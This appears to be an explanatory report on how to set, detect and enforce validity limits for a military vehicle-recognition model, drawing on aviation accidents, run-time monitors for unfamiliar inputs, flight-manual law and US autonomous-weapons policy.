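A demonstrated value would be misleading for the recogniser's maximum range, because it failed when testers tried it at 4 km. A demonstrated value suits the minimum range better. "Demonstrated down to 1,000 metres" would be accurate, since nobody knows whether the recogniser gets worse at closer range. The approving authority might still prefer to forbid closer use until someone tests it.

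The table keeps the most information but is the hardest to use. An operator with a vehicle at 3.4 km would have to estimate a rate between two rows, find the separate rows for snow, and decide whether the result was good enough. The percentages are also easy to misread. Someone might take a 3% false-report rate to mean that 97% of the reports are correct, but most of the reports in the earlier example were false. An enemy who obtained a copy of the table would also learn where the software is weakest.

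A drafter can include both, with the binding limit on the operator's page and the table in a separate section for planners, who have time to work out how many false reports to expect. Flight manuals have a similar division between their limitations and performance sections.

### How people use a stated reliability

Several experiments have examined how people use an automated aid when they know how often it is right. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) studied an aid that tries to recognise friendly soldiers by a signal from their transponders. If it receives no signal, it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot at simulated soldiers while the researchers varied the aid's reliability. The half who knew the reliability adjusted their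 readiness to shoot more appropriately than the half who didn't. This supports giving operators the reliability figures, but a simulator study of 24 people is limited evidence for a rule.

Explaining an aid's weaknesses can make people rely on it too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of a military training area, with help from an automated detector. After seeing it make mistakes, students distrusted even a reliable detector, unless they were told why it might err. That explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted. A note that "the recogniser may confuse snow-covered lorries with tanks" might therefore reassure an operator instead of warning them. The FAA's advice to write an instruction instead of describing a shortcoming seems sensible for this reason.

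People also give a stated accuracy less weight once they have seen a model perform. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked people online to predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model whose stated accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%. People followed the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, but the effect shrank after they saw how well it had done on their own tasks. For a weapon's crew, that experience could be a poor guide. An operator who has seen 50 correct labels in a row might dismiss the printed error rate, but even 50 independent successes are compatible with a true error rate as high as 5.8%. If all 50 vehicles were on bare soil, those successes also give no evidence about how the model performs on snow.

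Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. How participants used the advice depended partly on their knowledge of AI and partly on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent or less so. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to over-reliance, which is a reason to be wary of very short training courses.

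More text can raise confidence without adding anything useful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of chatbot answers that came with standard explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People overestimated accuracy less when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence. Chatbots are very different from weapons, but the result favours keeping the page of limits short.

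None of these experiments measured whether trained operators obey a written limit such as "only over bare soil" when a target appears just outside it. An army could test this in a simulator before relying on written limits.

### What the author leaves out

A well-written page can still omit the most important fact. Boeing mounted larger engines farther forward on the 737 MAX than on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail without input from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

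In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the crew's operating manual and training, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House transport committee. He argued that pilots wouldn't notice it and that it would act only far outside normal flight. The FAA group responsible for pilot training agreed, without knowing that Boeing was expanding MCAS to work at lower speeds and to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6.

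In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia set off MCAS, software that pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew, who had never heard of MCAS, tried to counter it until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged.

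Better manuals might not have prevented both fatal 737 MAX crashes. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines instructions for recognising and stopping the nose-down movements, and within days it told them about MCAS by name. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing the same fault followed part of the procedure but could not regain control, and 157 people died. The design was dangerous, and the printed instructions were hard for a crew to follow at low altitude with several alarms sounding.

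Even a perfect limitations section might not have mentioned MCAS, because it was a function, not a limitation. The FAA also prefers short flight manuals, which depend on someone choosing honestly what to leave out. Its draft revision would have manufacturers briefly describe each system and its intended use, but the FAA can only judge a description against what the manufacturer discloses.

The recogniser's developer could mislead an approving authority without writing anything false. It could submit the trials at 1, 2 and 3 km, leave out the failure at 4 km, and write "demonstrated to 3,000 metres". It could also retrain the software after the trials and describe the change as minor. The authority would then rely on an outdated account of the software, as the FAA group did with MCAS when it approved the manual. An authority could guard against both by asking for every trial, including the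 failures, and by checking that the weapon carries the version the testers used.

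## Detecting that a limit has been passed

An airline crew hears a warning when it flies too fast. But no instrument measures the size of the raindrops or the passengers' actual weight, and the crews of two American commuter flights had no clear sign that they had gone beyond what anyone had shown to be safe.

### Roselawn

On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, was circling near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land at Chicago. It was flying through freezing drizzle, which is made of liquid drops colder than 0°C that freeze on contact. The pilots had switched on the de-icing system. As they descended through 9,130 feet, the ailerons (the hinged panels that roll an aircraft) moved without crew input, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled over and dived into a field, killing all 68 people on board.

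The ATR 72 was approved for flight in icing. Its manufacturer had tested it against Appendix C of the US certification rules, which describes icing clouds by altitude, temperature, water content, drop size and extent. Appendix C left out larger drops because researchers knew very little about them when they gathered its data, according to the FAA's study of the accident, *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*.

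The omission affected the design of the wing. The ATR has inflatable rubber boots along the front edges of its wings to crack off ice. Designers typically decide how far back this protection must reach by calculating where drops 40 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across will land. Larger drops are heavier, so the air carries them around the wing less easily and they land farther back. In findings on the FAA's website (2022), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, estimated that some drops at Roselawn were as large as 2,000 microns, which would make them 125,000 times as heavy as a 40-micron drop. The boots cleared the ice they could reach, but a ridge of ice remained behind them and disrupted the airflow ahead of the ailerons.

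The NTSB thought the crew would probably have left the area if they had been able to see the ridge. Many crews also wrongly believed that an aircraft approved for icing could fly safely in any icing. France's investigators, the BEA, blamed the crew's procedures more than the NTSB did, and considered the instructions to airlines adequate given what anyone knew at the time. They agreed with the NTSB that authorities and industry had not sufficiently recognised the danger of freezing drizzle.

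### Cues for a condition nobody can measure

After the accident, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manuals of aircraft with similar boots and unpowered controls. FlightGlobal counted 18 directives covering 29 models. Pilots can't measure drops, so the directives listed things they could see: ice in places that don't normally collect it, ice on the wing behind the boots, and ice unusually far back on the propeller's nose cone. One limitation the FAA proposed prohibited flight in freezing rain or drizzle "as determined by the following visual cues".

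A directive in the Federal Register (1995) describes a cue found in tests on the ATR. In freezing drizzle, ice begins to form on the cockpit's forward side windows within 30 seconds and covers much of them. Appendix C conditions don't produce this ice, so the cue is quick and specific. Someone drafting limits for a targeting model could look for similar cues during trials. For example, if smoke thick enough to cause errors also hides a marker post at a known distance, an operator can check whether the post is visible instead of judging how thick the smoke is.

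The directives also banned the autopilot whenever these cues were present, because it could mask changes a pilot would otherwise feel through the controls. A targeting display could hide clues in the same way. If a recogniser's label keeps switching between "tank" and "lorry", software that smooths the label for easier reading removes a sign that something is wrong.

A wider icing rule took effect in January 2015. eCFR's *Appendix O to Part 25* describes freezing drizzle, with maximum drop diameters from 100 to 500 microns, and freezing rain, with larger drops. The companion rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supercooled large drop icing conditions* (2022), covers aircraft that weigh less than 60,000 pounds or have controls like the ATR's. A manufacturer seeking approval for flight in icing can show that such an aircraft is safe in all of these conditions or in a chosen part of them.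 It can also show that the aircraft can detect these conditions and leave them safely.

The rule allows for the time a crew needs to detect the condition. The manufacturer must add up the ice already on the aircraft, the ice that builds up before the crew can detect it, and the ice that forms in the two minutes after that, while they arrange to leave. The aircraft must still fly safely with all of this ice, plus what it collects on the way out. A targeting model needs a similar allowance. If an operator takes 20 seconds to notice drifting smoke, the testers should find out how many false reports the software makes in those 20 seconds, and whether anyone could act on them before the operator intervenes.

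Hood and Douglas report in *Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing* that more than ten years after Appendix O became law, no aircraft had shown direct compliance with it. They list detecting large drops and telling them apart from ordinary icing among the unsolved problems. Both work for Boeing and support an alternative way to comply, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulties. Still, a regulator can evidently require a means of detection before engineers have a practical way to prove that one works.

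### Air Midwest 5481

On 8 January 2003, a Beech 1900D commuter aircraft took off from Charlotte, North Carolina. Its nose rose too steeply, the pilots couldn't push it down, and the crash killed all 21 people on board. The pilots had spent several minutes discussing and recalculating the weight and balance, according to AIN's *misrigged elevator and tail heavy condition spelled doom* (2008). Their load sheet showed the aircraft within its limits, but the investigators' calculations in the NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004) showed that it was outside them.

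| | Load sheet | Limit | Investigators' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 17,028 lb | 17,120 lb | 17,700 lb, give or take 200 |
| Centre of gravity | 37.8% | 40% | 45.5%, give or take 2 |

The percentages show how far back the centre of gravity lies along the wing's average front-to-back width.

The pilots made an addition error of 10 pounds, but the airline's approved method introduced a larger one. It counted each adult as 175 pounds in winter, including hand luggage, and each checked bag as 25 pounds. After the accident, the FAA had operators of similar aircraft survey actual weights, and adults averaged about 21 pounds more than the method assumed and bags about 4 pounds more. For 19 passengers, the difference in adult weight alone comes to roughly 390 pounds. More care with the same method wouldn't have helped much. Even if the crew had counted the extra weight of two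 bags that a ramp agent had reported as heavy, the load sheet would still have shown the aircraft within its limits.

Even if the average passenger weight had been correct, an overweight flight could have gone undetected. If individual passengers' weights vary with a standard deviation of 40 pounds, the total for 19 passengers has a standard deviation of 40 × √19, or about 174 pounds. The load sheet showed only 92 pounds to spare, so around 30% of such flights would be over the limit by chance.

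The main cause of the accident was a maintenance error, not the loading. Mechanics had adjusted the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, so that it could move only about 7 degrees in the nose-down direction, half the correct range. At the aircraft's true weight and balance, the pilots needed 9 or 10 degrees. Slides by Renze for the NTSB investigation show how the two faults combined.

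| Centre of gravity | Elevator travel | Pitch control |
|---|---|---|
| Within limits | Normal | Adequate |
| Within limits | Restricted (the nine previous flights) | Critical |
| Well behind the limit | Normal | Marginal |
| Well behind the limit | Restricted (flight 5481) | Accident |

A correct load sheet would probably have kept flight 5481 on the ground until someone removed bags or passengers. A limit protects a crew only if they measure the condition accurately enough, and the closer they operate to the limit, the more accurate the measurement must be. The airline's method might have been adequate for an aircraft 1,000 pounds below its maximum weight.

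Kaakai and colleagues use the term "inlier" for data that a handling error makes look normal. In their example, an altitude of 20,000 feet, which is outside the permitted region, becomes 2,000 feet, which is inside it. Such errors are hard to detect because the wrong value looks ordinary. The load sheet for flight 5481 similarly made an illegal loading look legal.

### What sensors and people can check

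A targeting model's operating conditions fall into three groups, according to who or what can detect them.

| Means of detection | Conditions | How detection can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor | Range, depression angle, light | A wrong reading looks normal |
| A person | Snow, smoke | The person is busy or can't see enough of the scene |
| Neither, reliably | An unfamiliar object, a subtle change in the background | Nothing looks wrong |

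Engineers have long handled the first group. As Ryan and McDermid point out, simple sensor checks can show when a physical component has left its safe range. The sensor still has to measure the right thing. A laser rangefinder's beam can bounce off a branch in front of a vehicle and give too short a range, so a vehicle at 3,200 metres would appear to be within a limit of 2,800 metres. A light meter on a drone in sunshine won't show that the target is in a cloud's shadow.

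People can judge snow or smoke if they have time to look. An operator who supervises one drone can compare each scene with the limits page, but one who supervises twenty may look at a picture only after the software reports something. If nobody looks at the picture, snow and smoke move into the third group unless the designers add a sensor for them. Reducing the number of operators therefore also changes which limits can be enforced.

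The third group is the hardest to detect because the operator may see nothing unusual when, for example, a new type of farm machine appears or the local soil reflects slightly more infrared light than the soil in the training images. Designers can try to cover such cases with a run-time monitor, a separate function that checks during use whether a system is still inside its limits.

### Three kinds of run-time monitor

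The simplest monitor is a confidence threshold. A typical classifier gives each label a raw score *z* and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The monitor withholds the label if the largest share is below, say, 90%. Suppose the labels are tank, lorry and bus, and a picture of a tank gets raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. The share for "tank" is 97.6%. A picture of a combine harvester, which doesn't match any of the labels well, gets 1, −3 and −4. The share for "tank" is again 97.6%, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. A label that fits badly can therefore get a high share if the others fit much worse. For this reason, some monitors also use the overall size of the raw scores, which would distinguish these two pictures.

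Another kind of monitor measures distance from the training data. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images usually have similar lists. The monitor compares a new image's list with those of the training images and raises an alarm if even the nearest are far away. Developers can set the alarm distance so that 95% of familiar test images fall within it. But a network trained to separate tanks from lorries may have learned to ignore everything except tracks and a long barrel. The list for a tracked crane with its arm lowered could then be close enough to those for tanks to raise no alarm, because it omits the details that distinguish the crane from a tank.

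Developers can also train five models from different random starting points and have a monitor raise an alarm when their labels differ. Running all five takes about five times as much computing as running one, which may be too much for a small drone. The models also learned from the same images, so all five may have learned to rely on the same misleading background. They will then make the same mistake, and the monitor will not raise an alarm.

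### Detection and false-alarm rates

A monitor's performance is measured by the share of unfamiliar inputs it catches and the share of familiar ones it wrongly flags. Moving the threshold improves one and worsens the other, as with a recogniser's own two error rates.

Published results on detecting unfamiliar inputs vary widely. In a test on small photographs, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) set two detectors to accept 95% of familiar images. A plain confidence threshold also accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, while their improved method, ODIN, accepted 4.3%. But they tuned ODIN using some unfamiliar images, and a weapon's developers may have no examples of what the weapon will encounter.

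The results also depend on how unfamiliar the images are. Researchers often report the chance that a detector gives a random familiar image a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gets 50%. In the 2023 version of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, a confidence threshold on a classifier with 1,000 categories scored about 85% on this measure when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training set, but only 76% when they were similar to it. A weapon's designers have more reason to worry about similar images, since a self-propelled gun or a piece of construction machinery is much harder to tell from a tank than a household object is.

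Suppose that a recogniser examines 1,000 vehicles in a day, of which 20 are unfamiliar types. Its monitor flags 90% of the unfamiliar vehicles and 5% of the familiar ones, so it raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, and misses two unfamiliar vehicles. Nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false, and an operator who notices this may start to ignore them. If the developers make the monitor less sensitive, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar vehicles.

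These figures count each vehicle once, although a camera may take 30 pictures a second. With a 5% false-alarm rate per picture, a monitor would flag one or two pictures every second even if nothing had changed. Ryan and McDermid ask whether a brief departure from a model's working domain is tolerable. Developers could require alarms in, say, eight pictures out of ten before the monitor acts. That would remove many isolated false alarms, but it would delay detection and help less if the same odd shadow appeared in every picture.

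A detection rate measured in a real test, such as 90%, would apply only to the unfamiliar vehicles that testers had managed to find, so it might not hold for another new type or for a deliberate disguise.

### Theoretical limits

Better engineering will improve these rates, but mathematicians have shown that no detector can work in every situation. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied a detector that learns only from familiar data and then faces a mixture:

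*D* = (1 − π) *D*_familiar + π *D*_unfamiliar

The detector's developers don't know what share π of inputs are unfamiliar or what those inputs look like. Fang and colleagues call the task learnable if a single training method, given enough familiar data, can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate in every situation under consideration.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable if every possible situation is allowed, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a tank, which is familiar, and a haystack, which is not, look identical under snow at 3 km. A detector must either accept the image and be wrong about haystacks or reject it and be wrong about tanks. The better choice depends on how many of each there are, which can't be learned from more pictures of tanks.

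Removing the overlap doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues prove that, for one common type of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different forms, a number with about 24,000 digits, so the result offers little assurance to someone with a few thousand training images.

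They also find that detection is learnable in some practical cases, including when images differ clearly from the training set in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector and that developers need different methods for different situations.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, roughly meaning that one amount of data is enough for all the cases considered, from a weaker, non-uniform kind, where the amount needed can depend on the case. Several problems that are impossible to learn under the uniform definition become learnable under the weaker one, and they give training methods for the learnable problems. This is less encouraging for an approving authority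 than for researchers, because the authority can't easily tell whether a developer has collected enough data if the amount needed depends on a case that nobody has seen yet.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can support a limit but can't replace one. A drafter might write "Stop using the recogniser if the monitor raises an alarm", but shouldn't write "The recogniser may be used anywhere unless the monitor raises an alarm".

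### Limits that the machine enforces

Detection is most useful if something happens afterwards. On many modern airliners, the flight computers warn the pilots about certain limits and also stop the aircraft from crossing them, which engineers call flight envelope protection. If an A320 pilot pulls the sidestick fully back in normal operation, the computers limit the load to 2.5 g with the flaps retracted and keep the wing from reaching the angle at which it stalls. They also stop the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees. On the Boeing 777, by contrast, the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed it.

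This kind of protection depends on accurate sensor readings. In October 2008, a flight data unit on a Qantas A330 began to send false spikes in the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight computers reacted as though the aircraft were close to stalling and twice pushed the nose down in level cruise, injuring more than 100 people. Designers usually include several sensors and let the computers turn off some protections if the readings disagree, which leaves the pilots with more to do at a difficult moment.

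Run-time assurance extends the idea to software that is too complex to verify. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to do this for aircraft. A complex function runs the system most of the time, while a simpler safety monitor checks it. If the system is about to leave its safe region, a switch transfers control to a simple recovery function. Developers must thoroughly verify the monitor, switch and recovery function, but the complex function can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

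The US Air Force's F-16 has a system that works on similar principles, with a human pilot as the complex function. Its computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground for any reason, such as the pilot losing consciousness in a hard turn, the computer rolls it upright and pulls up.

A short program could check the hypothetical vehicle recogniser's software version, displayed range and camera angle, and block every label if any of them is outside its limit. Engineers could verify such a program because it only compares numbers. It would have to act slightly early. If the range is growing by 40 metres a second and the block needs three seconds to take effect, the program should start it 120 metres before the limit.

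The method doesn't work as well for unfamiliar objects, because a monitor that detects them is itself a complex learned function. Designers can avoid part of this problem by checking the recogniser's output instead of its input. An object's length is roughly its range multiplied by the angle it covers in radians, so an object that covers 6 milliradians at 2,000 metres is about 12 metres long. A tank's hull is about 7 metres long. If the object is a bus that the recogniser has labelled "tank", a simple program could reject the label without identifying the bus. The program would not catch the same error if the bus were seen from the front, because it would look much shorter. Other simple checks could confine the weapon to a marked area or cap the number of shots, which would limit the damage from a mistake but not prevent the mistake.

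### When holding fire is dangerous

Run-time assurance needs a safe state to fall back to, which for the F-16 is a climb. For a recogniser that helps an analyst search for tanks, the fallback could be to remove the labels and show the plain picture. The analyst would work more slowly but would no longer be misled by wrong labels. If the recogniser guides an armed drone, the drone could hold fire and return.

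After launch, there may be no harmless option. If confidence in the target drops, a missile can steer towards empty ground if there is any within reach, or destroy itself in the air and scatter fragments. If it lands without exploding, someone may find it later. The limits page should therefore state the last moment an operator can cancel an attack, and the monitor has to finish its checks before then.

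Holding fire can also kill the people a weapon is meant to protect. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark*, whose defensive gun was not set to fire automatically, and 37 sailors died. Fourteen months later, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Neither ship used a learned targeting model, but making "hold fire" the fallback in every case would guard only against disasters like the second.

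A crude calculation shows why the answer depends on the situation. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching object is a missile, *M* the deaths expected if the ship doesn't fire at a missile, and *C* the deaths if it fires at a civilian aircraft. Holding fire costs *pM* expected deaths and firing costs (1 − *p*)*C*. The two are equal when

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *M*)

With invented values of 40 for *M* and 200 for *C*, firing leads to fewer expected deaths only if *p* is above 83%. If the only civilian aircraft in the area carry two people, the threshold drops to about 5%. The calculation leaves out the law and much else. It also needs a reliable value of *p*, and when the monitor raises an alarm, the model's own estimate may be worthless.

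A ship under attack may have only seconds, so handing the decision to a person won't always help. A simple fallback rule could instead ignore the model's labels and use speed, height and direction, which radar can measure. For example, the ship could fire at anything that flies towards it very low and at nearly the speed of sound, which an airliner would not normally do.

Simple rules can also be wrong. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile from how it was flying. British investigators found that its classification criteria were very broad because they had to cover many kinds of missile. A fallback rule therefore needs its own trials, including tests with friendly and civilian aircraft.

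## Making the limits binding and enforcing them

The vehicle recogniser's limits page forbids its use over snow, but operators also need a reason to obey it. In civil aviation, a pilot who ignores the equivalent page in the flight manual can lose a licence, because a chain of legal documents makes the limits drawn from test results binding on the pilot. Armed forces have their own versions of this chain for aircraft, but these mostly cover whether an aircraft will fly safely, and much less whether a weapon will hit the right object.

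### From the certified design to the pilot's licence

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Under section 21.41 of the US regulations, the certificate includes the operating limitations, so a manufacturer can't quietly drop one later. The manufacturer prints the limitations in the approved flight manual, and section 91.9 requires whoever operates the aircraft to comply with them, even if they know nothing about the tests behind them.

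A pilot breaks the speed limit only by exceeding it deliberately. Most other limitations are not worded to require intent, so a pilot who takes off overweight because of an arithmetic mistake has still broken the rule.

The FAA can fine an airline up to about $75,000 per violation, a maximum that Congress tripled in 2024. It can fine a pilot only up to roughly $2,000, so it usually suspends or revokes the pilot's licence instead. The pilot can appeal to the NTSB and then to a federal court, so the agency that approved the limit doesn't make the final decision on whether the pilot broke it.

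Serious cases can go to a criminal court. On 2 February 2005, a Challenger business jet failed to lift off at Teterboro, New Jersey. It ran off the runway, crossed a highway and hit a warehouse. Everyone survived, but the two pilots and two people in a car were seriously hurt. The NTSB found that the centre of gravity was well forward of the limit, which kept the nose from rising at the normal speed. Federal prosecutors then showed that the charter company, Platinum Jet Management, had been falsifying loading records and filling its tanks wherever fuel was cheap, even when the extra fuel put the aircraft outside its limits. In 2010, a jury convicted the chief executive and his brother of conspiracy. They received prison sentences of 30 and 18 months.

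The pilots should have checked the loading, but the company's fuel-buying policy had made such breaches likely. A rule for targeting models would also need to apply to the organisation that sets policy. If a headquarters orders its units to search twice as much ground per day, and they can do so only by using the recogniser over crops and snow, punishing the operators won't change much.

### Finding breaches before an accident

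Prosecutors looked into Platinum Jet after a crash, but airlines find most of their own breaches much earlier, from recorded flight data. After each flight, a program checks the recordings for values beyond a set threshold, such as a speed above VMO. European rules require this monitoring for aeroplanes heavier than 27,000 kg, while American airlines do it voluntarily.

Airlines would have less reason to collect the data if it led to fines. Section 13.401 of the US regulations therefore bars the FAA from using data from an approved monitoring programme in enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Pilots can similarly report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. If the FAA later finds the violation, it will waive the penalty for a pilot who reported within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and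 meets a few other conditions. The FAA still records the violation.

These protections cover honest mistakes because regulators learn more from a pilot who explains a mistake than from one who hides it. Regulators can still punish deliberate breaches.

The recogniser could keep a similar log, recording the software version, displayed range and camera angle whenever it shows a label. In a hypothetical month, a unit's log might contain 4,000 labels, 40 of them at ranges beyond 2,800 metres. A program could find those 40 in seconds, but finding labels over snow would take longer because someone has to look at the pictures. If an inspector checks 200 pictures at random and finds no snow, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of labels over snow is 1.5%, so as many as 60 of the 4,000 could still have been over snow.

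Enforcing limits is harder for weapons than for airliners, for two reasons. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log, so it would have to transmit the data first, and an enemy may jam the transmission. A mistake may also have killed someone, and no army could promise to ignore that. It could still protect people who report breaches that caused no harm, such as an analyst who accepted a label at 3,100 metres and then noticed that the range was over the limit. Investigators would handle deaths separately.

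### Lawful departures

Under section 91.3 of the aviation regulations, the pilot in command may deviate from the rules in the same part, including the duty to obey the flight manual, to the extent needed to meet an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. For example, a crew with a fire on board shortly after take-off may land well above the maximum landing weight, because burning off fuel would take too long. Mechanics then inspect the aircraft for damage.

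The pilot must send the FAA a written report if the agency asks for one. Airline crews must report without being asked, within ten days of returning to their home base. The NTSB has refused to excuse pilots whose own carelessness caused the emergency.

Planned exceptions to the rules need permission in advance. An aircraft that doesn't meet its airworthiness requirements, but can fly safely, may get a special flight permit under section 21.197, typically to reach a repair base. The owner has to describe the route, the crew, what is wrong with the aircraft and any restrictions needed for safety. The FAA can also permit take-off above the maximum weight for a long flight over water, but the extra weight may consist only of fuel, the tanks to hold it and navigation equipment.

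The permit is easy to adapt to a targeting model. An army that wanted pictures of vehicles in snow could authorise a named unit to run the recogniser in those conditions for a month with no weapons connected. The permit would state the software version and an expiry date.

Emergency authority is harder to copy because an airline captain who lands overweight shares the danger with the passengers, while most of the danger from a wrong label falls on people near the target. A drafter could let a commander whose unit is under attack use the recogniser's reports as cues in snow, provided the commander explains the decision in writing afterwards. But that permission could lift only the validity limit. The commander would still have to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions, because the law of armed conflict has no exception for emergencies of this kind.

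### Military aircraft

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty governing international civil aviation, doesn't cover state aircraft, which include those used in military, customs and police services. Section 91.9 also applies only to civil aircraft. Neither therefore covers an army drone that carries the recogniser, and the armed forces have to approve their own aircraft.

Engineers at the US Navy's Naval Air Systems Command review a proposed configuration by subject, such as structures, flutter and software. An airworthiness official there then signs the flight clearance. The programme manager buying the aircraft can request a clearance but can't sign it. An interim clearance covers a test or a temporary change, while the limits in a NATOPS manual serve as the permanent clearance.

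When the standard manual doesn't cover an Army aircraft, often because the aircraft has been modified, the Army's airworthiness authority at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama issues an airworthiness release that gives the aircraft's operating instructions and limits. As in the Navy, the authority's engineers belong to the same service as the buyer but don't work for the programme office.

Britain separates the roles further, partly because of an accident. In September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. He recommended an independent regulator, and the government set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The defence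 ministry's purchasing organisation now recommends limits, and a separate authority signs the Release to Service on behalf of the head of the air force, navy or army.

| Document | Who signs | Relation to the buyer | Who may accept more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil flight manual | FAA or another civil authority | Separate from manufacturer and airline, though it delegates some work to manufacturers' staff | Pilot in an emergency; authority by permit |
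| US Navy flight clearance | Airworthiness official at Naval Air Systems Command | Outside the programme office, inside the same command | Acquisition officials, at a level that depends on the risk |
| US Army airworthiness release | Army airworthiness authority | Outside the programme office, inside the Army | Acquisition officials, at a level that depends on the risk |
| UK Release to Service | Release to Service Authority | Outside the purchasing organisation, inside the service | Named commanders called duty holders |

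Under the Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade each hazard by how likely it is and how much harm it could do. Programme managers may accept low and medium risks. More senior acquisition officials decide whether to accept serious and high risks, and a representative of the users must agree. In Britain, a duty holder is personally accountable for risks to life and may have to halt flying if those risks become intolerable. British rules also recognise a "clearance with limited evidence" and an "operational emergency clearance", so crews can see from the document that an approval has weaker support than usual or is only for emergencies.

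Those labels would suit a targeting model, because testers will often have some evidence about it but not enough. The American risk rules are harder to transfer, because the people who buy the weapon accept the risk and the people who use it agree, but nobody in the process represents the passengers of a bus that the recogniser might label as a tank.

Military airworthiness reviews also concentrate on keeping the aircraft flying and protecting people on the ground. The Navy could clear a drone to fly with the recogniser installed even if no one had decided up to what range its labels can be trusted. An armed force would have to extend the clearance to cover the recogniser's output or appoint someone else to sign off on it.

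The limits would also have to be enforceable against individuals. American service members can face a court-martial and up to two years' confinement under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice for violating a lawful general order. The order must be written as a command that carries punishment, since prosecutors can't rely on a regulation that only offers guidance. A commander with the power to issue general orders would have to adopt the limits page in one, because writing "The operator must" on the page is not enough by itself.

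### What US weapons policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dated 25 January 2023. It still appears to be in force. Sari (2026) cites it as the department's directive in a University of Exeter working paper. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July 2026 for updating the Pentagon's definitions, which suggests that they were still in place then.

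The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Four of its requirements are relevant to validity limits.

The first, on testing, requires developers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. This is more demanding than civil certification, which doesn't have to allow for an enemy. The directive also calls for new testing after changes to the system, including those that result from machine learning. But it specifies no error rate, sample size or confidence level, so a programme could in principle satisfy it with 30 trials or 300,000.

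Operators and commanders must also understand what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions. The military departments have to provide training and review it periodically, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. A limits page would be one way to meet this duty, though the directive doesn't call for one.

The provision closest to a validity limit requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time, an area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that are consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. Snow could count as an environmental constraint, but the provision ties the constraints to people's intentions, not to test results. If a commander intends to search a snow-covered valley, using a recogniser that has never been tested there could be consistent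 with those intentions even if it keeps producing false reports.

Finally, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases are exempt from the senior review. A recogniser that marks vehicles for an analyst would probably be exempt too. If the same software later began choosing targets for a drone, the review would apply, even though the software's error rate would be the same.

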